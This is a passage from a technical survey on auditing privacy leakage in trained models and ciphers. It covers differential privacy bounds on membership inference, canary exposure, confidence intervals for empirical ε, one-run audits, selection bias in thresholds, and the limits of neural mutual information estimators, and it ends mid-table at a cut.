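Differential privacy therefore limits the ratio between two probabilities and makes only a small allowance for their difference. Call two training sets adjacent if they differ in one record. A training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for all adjacent training sets D and D′ and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Dwork's original definition has no δ. Without it, removing a record can make an outcome at most e^ε times less likely, however rare the outcome is. Adding δ allows small exceptions. δ must be far below 1/n, because the program that publishes a random letter satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/n.

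The limit on membership inference follows in one step. Let D be the training set with the target record and D′ the same set without it. Let S contain every model for which the adversary answers "member". Then Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the true positive rate (TPR), Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] is the false positive rate (FPR), and the definition becomes

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

The definition covers every set S, so the inequality holds for every adversary. Exchanging D and D′ and looking at the answer "non-member" gives a companion inequality:

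1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ

Adding the two and rearranging gives a limit on the advantage:

advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

Salem and colleagues cite this as the tightest known bound. Yeom and colleagues had proved a looser bound, e^ε − 1, which is uninformative when ε is above 0.69 because it then exceeds 1.

With a δ small enough to ignore, the limits are:

| | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|
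| e^ε | 2.72 | 2,981 |
| Highest possible TPR at an FPR of 1% | 2.72% | 99.97% |
| Highest possible advantage | 0.46 | 0.9993 |
| Highest possible accuracy | 73.1% | 99.97% |

At ε = 1, an attacker who wrongly flags one non-member in 100 can correctly flag fewer than three members in 100. At ε = 8 and the same false positive rate, the main inequality would allow a true positive rate (TPR) of 2,981%, which is no limit, so the 99.97% limit comes from the companion inequality. The guarantee at ε = 8 is useful only at much lower false positive rates. If the attacker may wrongly flag only one non-member in 10,000, the highest possible TPR is 29.8%. A model trained with ε = 8 may well leak far less than these limits allow, but the guarantee does not ensure this.

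An auditor can also use the inequality in reverse. If an attack's measured rates violate it for some ε, even after allowing for statistical error, the true ε must be larger.

### The choice of pair decides what a result is about

Everybody in a small town may know that a certain woman is a patient at the hospital without knowing her diagnosis. A test of whether a model reveals the diagnosis should compare training sets that differ in which diagnosis her letter gives. A membership test compares training with and without her letter, so its result is weak evidence of whether the model reveals the diagnosis.

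*Beyond Membership* (Pradhan, Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues, 2025) shows how much this matters for differential privacy. Most software for private training calculates ε for add/remove adjacency, where one training set has a record that the other lacks. Protecting an attribute or label of a record known to be present requires substitute adjacency, where one version of the record replaces another. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding one, so an add/remove guarantee of (ε, δ) implies a weaker substitute guarantee of (2ε, (1 + e^ε)δ). An add/remove ε of 4 limits the TPR to 54.6% at an FPR of 1%, while the corresponding substitute ε of 8 allows up to 99.97%.

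The reason is that private training usually limits how far any single record can push the model's weights at each step, then adds random noise to hide the push. Replacing a record with one that pushes equally hard in the opposite direction changes the total twice as much as removing it would, but the noise stays the same.

Pradhan and colleagues constructed such opposing pairs and tested them on an image classifier whose last layer they trained privately. They trained 2,500 copies, half with one version of the record and half with the other, and guessed from each finished model which version it had been trained on. When training used each record often, the leakage they measured exceeded the add/remove ε but stayed within the substitute ε. This is consistent with the theory, and it shows that the add/remove figure overstates how well the training protects a label.

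They also trained a network from scratch on shopping data. Their attack stayed within the add/remove limit when they could change only the training example, but exceeded it when they could directly set the example's effect on the weights. An auditor using only the weaker attack would have seen no sign that add/remove was the wrong guarantee for this purpose.

### Planted secrets

An auditor who plants a secret can compare more than two candidates. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) introduced a measure of what they call unintended memorisation, the retention of details that don't help a model with its task. The measure compares the planted secret with every other value it could have had.

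In an early experiment, researchers added the sentence "My social security number is 078-05-1120" to five megabytes of financial news and trained a small text-completion model on the result. The model was much too small to store all its training data, but when given the sentence up to "078-", it completed the number correctly.

To turn this into a measurement, the auditor fixes a format such as "The random number is", followed by nine digits, and picks the digits at random. After training, the auditor ranks all possible values by how likely the model finds them. With R for the number of possible values, the exposure of the planted secret is

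exposure = log2(R) − log2(rank)

A nine-digit number has a billion possible values, so the maximum exposure, at rank 1, is about 29.9. In one test, Carlini and colleagues planted 281265017 and found it at rank 1. The model assigned it about 15 times the probability of the second-ranked number, which differed by a single digit. They also used exposure to check Smart Compose, a Google product that suggests text as people write emails and was trained on millions of users' messages.

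Exposure determines how often an adversary wins the two-candidate game. An adversary who sees the planted secret and a random decoy, and picks the one to which the model assigns the higher probability, is right with a probability of about 1 − 2^(−exposure). That is 50% at an exposure of 1 and 99.9% at an exposure of 10. A secret that was not in the training data is equally likely to have any rank, so its exposure will be above 1 about half the time. A single canary with an exposure of 2 or 3 is therefore not much evidence of a leak. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026), which applies the measure to models that predict people's movements, nonetheless equates an exposure of 0 with no memorisation.

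Low exposure isn't much evidence of safety either, because it can depend on how the auditor planted the secret. Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Secret Code*, trained language models to rewrite emails that ended in a four-digit code. When the code was visible in the email to be rewritten, the models learned to copy it and could not recall it later without seeing it there, even after many repetitions. When the code was hidden and the models had to supply it, they could learn to recall it reliably.

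The other canaries in the training data also affected a code's exposure. In one model trained by Schwarzschild and colleagues, codes that appeared only twice had clearly raised exposure when other codes in the same run appeared up to 64 times. When they trained the model again with every code appearing just twice, exposure fell to the level of codes it had never seen.

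## When does a successful attack give a sound lower bound?

Suppose the hospital's auditor runs a membership attack that wins clearly more often than chance. The success gives a lower bound on leakage only if neither luck nor anything outside the model can explain it. An audit has to meet five conditions:

1. Chance decides which records go into training. The auditor tosses a coin for each record or each training run, so members and non-members differ systematically in nothing but membership.
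2. The auditor tests the attack on fresh samples, drawn independently of the ones used to build it.
3. The auditor fixes the whole attack before seeing any test results. This includes the threshold, meaning the score above which the attack answers "member".
4. The trials are independent of each other, or a proof shows that the calculation still holds when they are not.
5. The reported figure comes from a confidence interval, which allows for luck.

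The bound on the whole scheme's leakage remains valid even if a fresh sample happens to match an old one, as many did in Dani and colleagues' cipher experiment.

A poor attack gives a low bound, but the bound is still true. The auditor doesn't have to understand how the attack works either, so they can use a neural network they can't interpret.

### From error rates to ε

Differential privacy limits an attack's true positive rate (TPR) to e^ε times its false positive rate (FPR), plus δ. Solving for ε gives

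ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

and the companion inequality, for the answer "non-member", gives

ε ≥ ln((1 − FPR − δ) / (1 − TPR))

The auditor reports the larger of the two, or zero if both are negative.

The formulas apply to the attack's true rates, but the auditor only has counts from a limited number of trials. *Debugging Differential Privacy* (Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of how using those counts directly can go wrong. If an attack flags a single member and no non-members, its measured FPR is zero, so the first formula gives an infinite ε. Two more trials could produce one false positive and one missed member, and the bound would fall to zero.

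Auditors usually handle this with Clopper-Pearson limits, which are calculated directly from the binomial distribution. The upper limit for the FPR is the rate at which a false-positive count at or below the observed one would have a probability of 2.5%. The lower limit for the TPR is the rate at which a true-positive count at or above the observed one would have that probability. Each limit is wrong at most 2.5% of the time, so both are right at least 95% of the time. The auditor then uses the two limits in the formulas in place of the measured rates.

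When there are no false positives in n trials, we can find the limit on the FPR by setting the probability of that result, (1 − FPR)^n, to 0.025. This gives a limit of 1 − 0.025^(1/n), which is 0.735% for 500 trials.

Suppose the auditor trains 500 models with a canary and 500 without it, and that δ is zero. Four possible results are:

| True positives | False positives | TPR is at least | FPR is at most | ε is at least |
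|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 16.6% | 0.735% | 3.1 |
| 500 | 0 | 99.3% | 0.735% | 4.9 |
| 300 | 200 | 55.6% | 44.4% | 0.22 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.5% | 13.0% | 0 |

With 100 true positives and no false ones, the ratio of the limits is about 22.6, and its logarithm is 3.1. A perfect attack raises this to 4.9, the highest figure that 500 trials on each side can give, however much the model reveals about its training set. This maximum grows only with the logarithm of the number of trials, so even a perfect attack needs about 11,000 models on each side to show that ε is at least 8.

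The attack with 300 true and 200 false positives has the same measured advantage, 0.2, as the attack with 100 and 0. Its bound on ε is far lower because the bound depends on the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate, and an attack with many false positives can't achieve a high ratio. The last attack flags members and non-members equally often, so the formulas return zero and the auditor learns nothing.

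The 95% confidence level means that if the auditor repeated the entire audit many times, at most 5% of the reported bounds would be higher than the true ε.

### Audits that refuted a guarantee

A sound lower bound is most useful when it is higher than the claimed ε, because the claim is then false. Tramèr and colleagues tested Backpropagation Clipping, a published training method. Its open-source code trained a network to recognise handwritten digits with 98.9% accuracy, at a claimed ε of 0.21 and δ of 10^−5.

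They added one image, with a wrong label and a checkerboard pattern in the corner, to the standard training set of 60,000 digits. They trained 100,000 models with this image and 100,000 without it. Their attack computed each model's loss on the image, a measure of how badly the model predicts the label, and classified the image as a member of the training set if the loss was below 2.64.

The attack produced 4,922 true positives and 174 false positives. If the claimed privacy guarantee held, an attack with 174 false positives would have at most about 216 true positives. Even with confidence limits wide enough to fail in fewer than one in ten billion audits, the lower bound on ε was 2.79, more than ten times the claimed value.

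This attack was weak by ordinary standards. It missed 95% of the models trained on the image, and its overall accuracy was about 52.4%. It was still enough to contradict the guarantee, because the guarantee was so strict and false positives were so rare.

Tramèr and colleagues tried 25 different images to find one that worked well, then searched for the best threshold. They did this on separate models, which they discarded before the real test. They also point out that a failure to refute the guarantee with the chosen image would not have confirmed it, because the guarantee covers every possible image.

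The fault was in the code, which added too little noise by a factor equal to the number of examples processed at once (4,096 in this experiment). The method's developers accepted the finding and began correcting the noise.

In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) looked inside the programs for such faults. They ran each program on two datasets that differed in one record, using the same random numbers and forcing every noise-adding step to return the same output in both runs. Any other part of the program that then behaved differently had to be using private data without protection. They also checked whether the values entering a noise-adding step differed by more than the limit the program used to set the amount of noise.

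Cebere and colleagues tested 12 open-source libraries and report 13 privacy violations. In SmartNoise, the code limited extreme values in a copy of the data but did its calculation on the original. In Synthcity, the noise could drop to zero under some settings. Opacus, a library for private training, used the exact number of records in the dataset, which is private if the guarantee covers adding or removing a record. The researchers say this problem matters for small datasets and shrinks as the dataset grows.

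If a program breaks its own rules on a particular pair of datasets, that pair is a counterexample, so no confidence interval is needed. It shows that the proof of privacy doesn't apply to the code as written, but the auditor still has to measure an attack's success to find out how much an attacker could learn.

### Auditing in one training run

Tramèr and colleagues trained more than 250,000 models in all, which took 50 hours on eight graphics processors because the models were tiny. Nobody could afford to do this with a large language model. Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, showed how to get a valid bound from a single model:

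1. Prepare a set of canaries and toss a fair coin for each one to decide whether it goes into the training data.
2. Train one model on the chosen canaries and the rest of the data.
3. Give each canary a score, for example how much training reduced the model's loss on it.
4. Guess "in" for the canaries with the highest scores and "out" for those with the lowest, and abstain on the others.
5. Count the correct guesses.

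All the guesses are about the same model, so they may be right or wrong together, and the Clopper-Pearson calculation for independent trials doesn't apply. Earlier auditors used many canaries at once and assumed independence. Steinke and colleagues proved that the coin flips make this assumption unnecessary.

The proof is short when δ is zero. Take the trained model as given, and suppose somebody has revealed the coins for all the canaries before a certain one. Differential privacy says that this model was at most e^ε times as likely to result with the next canary as without it, and the other way round. The coin was fair, so by Bayes' rule the auditor's guess about it is right with a probability of at most

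e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

This holds however the earlier coins landed. The chance of getting at least a given number of guesses right is therefore no higher than the chance of getting at least that many heads from independent tosses of a coin with that bias. If an auditor gets 750 out of 1,000 guesses right, ε is at least about 0.98 at 95% confidence. As the number of guesses grows at the same accuracy, the bound approaches ln 3, about 1.10. When δ is above zero, the bound needs a correction, which can grow with the number of canaries.

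Steinke and colleagues tried this on an image classifier, with 5,000 canaries among 50,000 training images. For models with a proven ε of 1, 2, 4 and 8, they reported lower bounds of 0.7, 1.2, 1.8 and 3.5. The canaries lowered the model's accuracy by about two percentage points at an ε of 8.

These results required an auditor who could see every step of training and directly set a canary's effect on the model. When the auditor could only add ordinary images and look at the final model, the bounds were much weaker, and they weakened further as the amount of other training data grew. *UniAud* (2025) makes the same point about later methods, warning that one-run audits without access to the training process may understate the real risk. *Detectability without Interference* (2026) notes that some of the best-known membership attacks are also unavailable because they rely on training additional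 models for comparison.

Better attacks would not have closed the whole gap. In an idealised test, Steinke and colleagues simulated 100,000 secret bits, each hidden by Gaussian noise, and made guesses that were as good as the noise allowed. The exact ε was 4.38, but their best lower bound was 2.675, from 1,439 correct guesses out of 1,510.

In *Tight Privacy Audit in One Run*, Xiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) derived tighter bounds from the same guesses. They used the full curve that gives the lowest possible rate of missed members for each false positive rate, rather than a single pair of ε and δ. They also accounted for the auditor releasing only the most confident guesses, which should be right more often than the rest. Their bounds came close to the true value for Gaussian noise. The auditor has to specify which curve the program is supposed to obey, and for plain Gaussian noise that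 curve is known exactly.

A better calculation cannot help when the guesses themselves contain too little information. Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett (2025), in *How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?*, describe three programs with no privacy guarantee at all (their ε is infinite) that a one-run audit can hardly tell from perfectly private ones:

- Name and Shame publishes one record chosen at random. The auditor knows for certain about that record but has to guess blindly about all the others.
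- All or Nothing publishes the whole dataset with a small probability p and otherwise publishes nothing. A single run usually produces nothing, so the average accuracy is only ½ + p/2.
- XOR takes a dataset of zeros and ones and publishes only whether the number of ones is odd or even. Anyone who knows all the other records can work out the last one. The one-run auditor doesn't know the others, because coins decided them too, and stays at 50%.

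An auditor who ran any of these programs often enough on two well-chosen datasets would eventually find the leak. Keinan and colleagues call the problem in the XOR example interference, and find that it is a major obstacle in auditing the standard method of private training, which adds up the effects of many records at every step. The low bounds are still valid in all of these cases, but they are far below the true leakage.

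### Choosing the threshold afterwards

An attack usually gives each model or canary a score, and the auditor needs a threshold to turn the scores into guesses. If the auditor tries many thresholds on the test results and reports the highest ε, some thresholds will do well by luck, and a confidence interval for one fixed threshold does not account for this.

In *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) used simulations where they knew the true answer to measure how often picking the best threshold afterwards produces a lower bound above the truth. They ran 10,000 audits for each setting at a nominal 95% confidence, so this should have happened in at most 5% of audits, but in the worst setting it happened in 19.4%. The failure rate in that setting rose with the number of samples on each side, from 1.8% with 100 to 8.9% with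 1,000 and 19.4% with 10,000.

An auditor who works this way could wrongly report a privacy violation in a correct program up to one time in five. Few people noticed because most attacks are so weak that even an inflated lower bound usually stays below the proven ε.

Dorseuil and colleagues also repeated several published audits. Valid methods gave bounds 5% to 93% lower where the original audit had picked the best threshold after seeing the results. The largest drop was in an influential audit by Nasr and colleagues, where the bound fell from 0.54 to 0.04 for a proven ε of 1, and from 3.11 to 1.84 for a proven ε of 4.

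The one-run results above have the same problem, since Steinke and colleagues tried several numbers of guesses and reported the best. They acknowledged in their paper that this lowers the confidence. In the repetition, valid methods gave bounds that were 34% lower for a proven ε of 1 and 13% lower for a proven ε of 8. The figures of 0.7 to 3.5 are therefore reasonable estimates, but not bounds at 95% confidence.

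Not all of the reduction is bias. The valid methods are overcautious, and in the simulations they exceeded the truth in fewer than 0.5% of audits when 5% would have been acceptable. An auditor can choose among several:

- Pick the threshold on one part of the data and calculate the bound on the rest.
- Fix a list of thresholds in advance and divide the permitted error among them, which is the Bonferroni correction that Calderon and colleagues used for their ciphers.
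- Use a wider interval that holds for all thresholds at once. This requires independent trials, so it doesn't work for one-run audits.
- Split the data into, say, five parts, pick a threshold on each part in turn, test it on the other four, and divide the permitted error by five.

Dorseuil and colleagues suggest the last method as a default. The auditor has to choose the method before seeing the scores, because reporting the best of several valid bounds repeats the same mistake.

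A lower bound on ε should come from the lower end of a confidence interval, but auditing software can use the upper end instead. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool from Meta that calculates a 95% interval for ε at each of many thresholds and reports the highest upper end as the "empirical epsilon". In one of the paper's examples, the interval at a single threshold runs from −0.75 to 1.76. Those data are compatible with no leakage, yet under its rule the tool would report at least 1.76.

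The same calculation treats the canaries as independent, which Melis and colleagues acknowledge is wrong when one model is trained on all of them. They offer a one-run method for that case, but in their tutorial for it they again pick the number of guesses that gives the highest ε.

### Success without a leak

All these calculations assume that the member records were chosen at random. An outsider studying a finished language model usually can't assume this. They have to compare texts that were probably in the training data with texts that probably weren't, and the two sets may differ in date or style.

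If the hospital trained its model on all the letters it had up to the end of 2024, and the auditor used letters from 2025 as non-members, a program that reads the date at the top of each letter would classify every letter correctly. With 500 letters of each kind, the formula from the worked example would give a lower bound of 4.9 on ε. It would give the same bound for a model trained on none of the letters, because the program doesn't use the model.

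*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) tested "blind" attacks, which look at the texts but never query the model, on the data from published evaluations of membership attacks on large general-purpose models. Simple blind attacks reliably separated members from non-members and did better than the real attacks. The paper concludes that such evaluations cannot be trusted, and that nobody should rely on the attacks to detect copyrighted training data or to check whether a developer has removed data from a model.

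Blind attacks are also an easy way to check any new result. If a blind attack does as well as the membership attack on the same texts, the result is not evidence of leakage. But beating one blind attack doesn't make the membership attack's bound sound, because a better blind attack might have found a larger difference between the two collections. The reliable remedy is to compare texts that were randomly divided before training.

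*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) considers an author who wants to prove to a third party, such as a court, that a company trained a model on their work. The author has to show that the attack has a low false positive rate, meaning it would rarely classify the work as training data if the company had not used it. To measure this rate, the author would need models that resemble the company's but were trained without the work. The author doesn't know what else was in the training data and can't afford to retrain a large model, so the rate remains unknown.

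Zhang and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that avoid the problem. One is a membership test on specially made canaries. For example, an author could generate 1,000 random strings, publish one with the work, and keep the other 999 private. If the company didn't use the work, the published string is no more likely than the others to be the one the model assigns the highest probability, so its chance of ranking first is one in 1,000. The author therefore knows the false positive rate without training a model.

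Watermarked data can work similarly, with a hidden, randomly chosen signal spread through the text instead of a separate string. The third option is to extract the work by getting the model to reproduce a passage so long and distinctive that a chance match is very unlikely.

Canaries and watermarks have to be in the text before the company collects it. An author who published without them can still try extraction, but that works only if the model has memorised the text well enough to reproduce it.

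## Does a neural estimate of mutual information give a better bound?

A guess between two options can reveal at most one bit, however much a system leaks. Some researchers therefore try to estimate the total leakage, measured as the mutual information between a secret and what the adversary sees. *How Much Privacy Does Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation Guarantee?* (2022) estimates it for models that many participants train together without pooling their data. Kim and colleagues estimated it for ciphers and got sizeable values for schemes on which their classifier had done no better than chance.

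### From a formula to a network

The entropy H(X) of a secret X measures how uncertain somebody is about it beforehand. H(X|Y) is the average uncertainty that remains once they have seen an output Y. The mutual information is the difference:

I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Mutual information is measured in bits if the logarithms are base 2 and in nats if they are natural logarithms. One bit is 0.693 nats. If X is a random 16-bit number and Y reveals it completely, their mutual information is 16 bits, or 11.1 nats. Mutual information is zero only if X and Y are independent. When X is a message and Y is its ciphertext, independence means perfect secrecy.

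An auditor usually has only samples to work with, and a formula by the mathematicians Donsker and Varadhan needs nothing more. Call a secret and the output it produced a real pair, and a secret with the output of some other secret a shuffled pair. Let T be any function that gives each pair a score. Then

I(X; Y) ≥ (average of T over real pairs) − ln(average of e^T over shuffled pairs)

The two sides are equal if T is the logarithm of how many times more likely a pair is among real pairs than among shuffled ones. *Mutual Information Neural Estimation* (Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues, 2018) introduced MINE, which trains a neural network to serve as T by adjusting its weights to raise the right-hand side. The network learns to distinguish real pairs from shuffled ones. If the two averages were exact, a badly trained network would still give a valid bound, though a low one.

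In practice the averages come from a sample, and the result may then not be a bound. Suppose a secret is one of a million equally likely values and the output reveals it, so the true mutual information is ln 1,000,000, or 13.8 nats. Let T be 20 when the output matches the secret and 0 otherwise. A shuffled pair matches one time in a million, but e^20 is about 485 million, so these matches dominate the average of e^T. That average is about 486, its logarithm is 6.2, and the formula correctly gives 20 − 6.2 = 13.8. However, a sample of 10,000 shuffled pairs has a 99% chance of containing no match. The measured average is then 1, its logarithm is 0, and the estimate is 20. If training raised the score for a match to 40, the estimate would usually be 40.

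*Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* (McAllester and Stratos, 2018) traces the problem to such unseen rare events. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) concludes that MINE's estimates are "neither an upper or lower bound". Overfitting makes the problem worse, because a network that has memorised its training pairs can give them any score.

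*Neural Estimation and Optimization of Directed Information over Continuous Spaces* (2022) is more optimistic. It notes that MINE provably gives a lower bound in the limit of large samples, and infers that overestimates should be rare. But getting close to that limit may take a very large number of samples. Belghazi and colleagues published a theorem that a moderate number is enough, but McAllester and Stratos found an error in its proof. With the error corrected, the number the theorem requires grows exponentially with the largest score the network can give.

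### The estimates for ciphers

Kim and colleagues reused the data from their classifier test, in which half the messages were zeros. They began with cases where the true mutual information is known. The estimate was 9.17 nats for unencrypted data, where the true value is 11.1, and 0.0092 for the one-time pad, where the true value is zero. They also XORed every message with the same key. This loses no information, so the true value should still be 11.1, but the estimate fell to 5.16.

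Their estimates for standard ciphers, in nats, were:

| Scheme | Small network | Large network | Classifier (large network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DES | 0.733 | 1.916 | 100% |
| Plain RSA | 0.729 | 1.481 | 100% |
| AES-ECB | 0.062 | 0.707 | 100% |
| DES with random padding | 0.138 | 1.795 | 50.03% |
| RSA with random padding | 0.042 | 1.342 | 49.45% |
| AES-CTR | 0.034 | 0.263 | 50.51% |

With the large network, the mutual information estimate for padded RSA is almost twice the estimate for AES-ECB, even though the classifier successfully attacks AES-ECB every time. An auditor who ranked the schemes by these estimates would put AES-ECB among the safest.

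The classifier also gives the better bound on AES-ECB. A message is equally likely to be zeros or random, so knowing which it is gives ln 2, or 0.693 nats, of information. A classifier that is always right recovers all of it. The small MINE network's estimate was less than a tenth of that.

### What could explain the disagreement

The two tests measure different things, so they can disagree without either being wrong. The classifier takes only a ciphertext as input, while the MINE network also takes a message and scores how well the two match. For example, a scheme could encrypt the message of zeros with a one-time pad and send every other message unencrypted. The ciphertexts would look random for both the zeros message and random messages, so the classifier would stay at 50%, but a MINE network could easily match the random messages with their ciphertexts.

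For padded RSA, though, a real 1.342 nats would mean that the network had broken the encryption. A network that learned only to recognise ciphertexts of zeros could extract at most 0.693 nats. (Three of the estimates for the deterministic schemes, 0.707, 0.729 and 0.733, are close to this figure, which suggests that those networks learned only that.) To extract more, the network would have to match individual random messages with their ciphertexts, and anyone could then use it to win the IND-CPA game by submitting two random messages and checking which one better fits the ciphertext that comes back. It is far more likely that the figure is wrong as a measure of what the network extracted than that a network with four hidden layers broke padded RSA.

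Kim and colleagues rejected overfitting as an explanation, arguing that an overfitted network would score close to zero on the test set, whereas their test estimates were about as high as those in training. The first half of this argument is correct. If a network with fixed weights can't distinguish fresh real pairs from fresh shuffled ones, its average score is the same on both. The logarithm of the average of e^T is never below the average of T, so the estimate is zero or less on average. They had also added a penalty designed by Choi and Lee (2020), in *Combating the Instability of Mutual Information-based Losses via Regularization*, to stop the network's scores from drifting or exploding. For given scores, this penalty can only lower the estimate.

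The remaining explanation is something in how Kim and colleagues ran the test. Their algorithm ends with the instruction to "iterate through and estimate MI of test set", which leaves open whether the network kept learning from the test pairs. If it did, it could have memorised them. Test and training estimates would then agree, and the larger network would give higher estimates, as it did in every row of the table. This is a guess, and a difference in how they prepared real and shuffled pairs might have had the same effect. The one-time pad doesn't settle the question, because they tried the baselines on only one network and never measured the other's estimate when the true mutual information is zero.

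The published analyses of MINE support the more general point that a positive estimate is not by itself evidence of a leak. Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman (2025), in *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data*, write that there is no accepted test for detecting when neural estimators fail. They propose a test that repeats the estimate on smaller subsamples to expose bias and reports a confidence interval. It works when a few hidden variables account for the dependence between X and Y, but a good cipher is designed to leave no such simple structure.

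Newer estimators don't remove the difficulty. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared several families of estimators and found none that performed best in every setting. *MIST* (2025) trains a network to estimate mutual information directly from a dataset, but acknowledges that its estimates have no theoretical guarantee of converging to the true value.

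### A ceiling on what samples can show

Some limits apply to every estimator. McAllester and Stratos consider any method that takes N samples and returns a lower bound on mutual information that is correct at least 99% of the time, whatever distribution the samples come from. They prove that, for N of 50 or more, such a method will with at least 96% probability return no more than

2 ln N + 5 nats

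The reason is that a sample from a small set of possible secrets can look like a sample from a huge one. Suppose an auditor collects N pairs and every secret is different. The secrets may come from all 2^128 strings of 128 bits, or from a fixed list of about 148N² strings. Even with the list, N draws would contain a repeat only about 0.3% of the time, so the auditor can't tell which source was used. If the secrets come from the list, an output can reveal at most ln(148N²), or about 2 ln N + 5 nats, because that is the entropy of the secret. A method that has to be right in both cases therefore can't report more than this, even when the secrets come from all 2^128 strings.

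A 128-bit secret contains 88.7 nats. A bound that high would take at least 1.5 × 10^18 samples, while the 20,000 pairs in Kim's test set could support a bound of at most 24.8 nats. For the Donsker-Varadhan formula, McAllester and Stratos derive a stricter ceiling of ln N, under which a bound of 88.7 nats would need 2^128 pairs, as many as there are possible secrets. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2019) similarly shows that even with the best possible T, MINE needs a number of samples proportional to e^I to keep its random error steady.

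An auditor who plants the secret can avoid this ceiling, because they chose its distribution and don't have to infer it from samples. Suppose they draw a fresh 128-bit secret for each of 100 independent runs, and an attack recovers all 100. The attack's true error rate is then at most 3.6%, at 97.5% confidence. Fano's inequality, which converts an error rate into a limit on the remaining uncertainty, puts the mutual information at 123 bits or more. If the attack produces probabilities instead of a single answer, the auditor can use an older bound that Poole and colleagues describe:

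I(X; Y) ≥ H(X) − (average of −ln q(X|Y))

Here q(X|Y) is the probability that the attack assigned to the true secret. The awkward average of e^T no longer appears, and when the secret is a fair coin flip, the last term is the classifier's cross-entropy. An ordinary classifier, evaluated on fresh data with a confidence interval, therefore already gives a sound lower bound on mutual information.

### Complete information that nobody can use

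Even an exact value for the mutual information would not have answered Kim and colleagues' question. The owner of the key must be able to decrypt, so under a fixed key a ciphertext determines its message (in counter mode, the adversary also has to see the counter). H(X|Y) is then zero, and the mutual information equals the full entropy of the message. For AES-ECB and one-block messages of the kind Kim and colleagues used, this is 65 bits, or 45 nats, while the large network's estimate was 0.707 nats. For padded RSA, the mutual information also equals the message's full entropy, so the figure of 1.342 nats is too low. But no known efficient adversary can use any of this information, which is the gap between statistical and computational indistinguishability.

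Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed a measure that takes the adversary's abilities into account. First choose a class V of predictors, for example all neural networks of a certain size. Each predictor assigns probabilities to the possible values of the secret. H_V(X) is the lowest average penalty, −ln of the probability given to the true value, that any predictor in V achieves without seeing the output. H_V(X|Y) is the lowest it achieves after seeing it. The usable information is

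I_V(Y → X) = H_V(X) − H_V(X|Y)

If V contains every possible predictor, usable information equals ordinary mutual information. With a smaller class, processing data can increase its usable information about a secret, as in Xu and colleagues' example of decryption, even though processing can never increase the mutual information. Usable information can also depend on the direction of prediction. If a function is easy to compute but hard to invert, an efficient predictor can compute the output from the input but can't recover the input from the output.

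The four-outcome example from the first section shows how much the usable information depends on V. With all predictors allowed, one draw provides 0.154 bits about which source produced it. Predictors that see only whether the outcome is in {1, 3} or {2, 4} can use 0.029 bits. Predictors that see only whether it is in {1, 4} or {2, 3} can use none. All three figures are exact, and the two sources are the same in each case.

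Usable information is also easier to estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that if the predictors' log-probabilities stay within fixed limits, the best result on a sample is close to the true value. The error is bounded in both directions, and the bound depends on the sample's size and how flexible the class is. For a simple class, such as linear predictors, a result near zero can therefore show that no member of the class extracts much information.

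The guarantee has two limitations in an audit with neural networks. First, it assumes that somebody has found the best predictor in V for the sample. Ordinary training doesn't ensure this, and if V is very flexible, the permitted error can be too large to be informative. Second, the guarantee applies only to predictors in V, whereas a cipher has to resist all efficient programs, and nobody can search through all of those. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proves that pseudorandom strings look almost maximally random to every observer limited to polynomial time, but the proof assumes that the generator is secure.

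## Why can a trained classifier miss leakage that is there?

A classifier may score 50% because there was nothing to find or because it missed a leak. The total variation distance (TV) is the advantage of the best possible distinguisher, one that sees everything an attacker would see and has unlimited computing power. A trained network can lose part of that advantage in five ways:

TV − advantage = inputs + computation + network + samples + training

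- Inputs: the auditor gives the classifier less than an attacker would have.
- Computation: the inputs differ between the two sources, but detecting the difference takes more computing than anybody can afford.
- Network: a feasible program could detect it, but no setting of this network's weights does.
- Samples: a good setting exists, but there are too few training examples to single it out.
- Training: the examples would single it out, but training changes the weights in small steps and never gets there.

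The losses from inputs, computation and network can't be negative. Those from samples and training can partly cancel, because stopping training early sometimes keeps a network from memorising a small training set.

An auditor can't tell from the classifier's accuracy how large any of these losses is. For one small cipher, though, researchers have tried so many distinguishers on the same task that they can estimate some of the losses.

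### What a table of differences left out

The cipher is SPECK32/64, which Dani and colleagues also tested. Cryptographers study versions with fewer than its full 22 rounds to see how quickly the leakage fades. In differential cryptanalysis, they encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a fixed set of bits and compare the two ciphertexts. After a few rounds, some ciphertext differences are still much more common than others, so a table of the probability of every possible difference can serve as a distinguisher. It classifies a pair as related if its ciphertext difference is more likely for a related pair of messages than for a random pair.

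*Using AI for Block Cipher Cryptanalysis* (Gohr, 2019) compared such a table with a neural network that received both ciphertexts of each pair. The network was more accurate at every length from five to eight rounds. *A Deeper Look at Machine Learning-Based Cryptanalysis* (Benamira, Gerault and colleagues) and *More Insight on Deep Learning-aided Cryptanalysis* (Bao, Lu and colleagues) later presented distinguishers for the same task that don't use machine learning.

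| Rounds | Difference table | Gohr's network | Benamira, no learning | Bao, no learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 91.1% | 92.9% | 93.0% | 93.6% |
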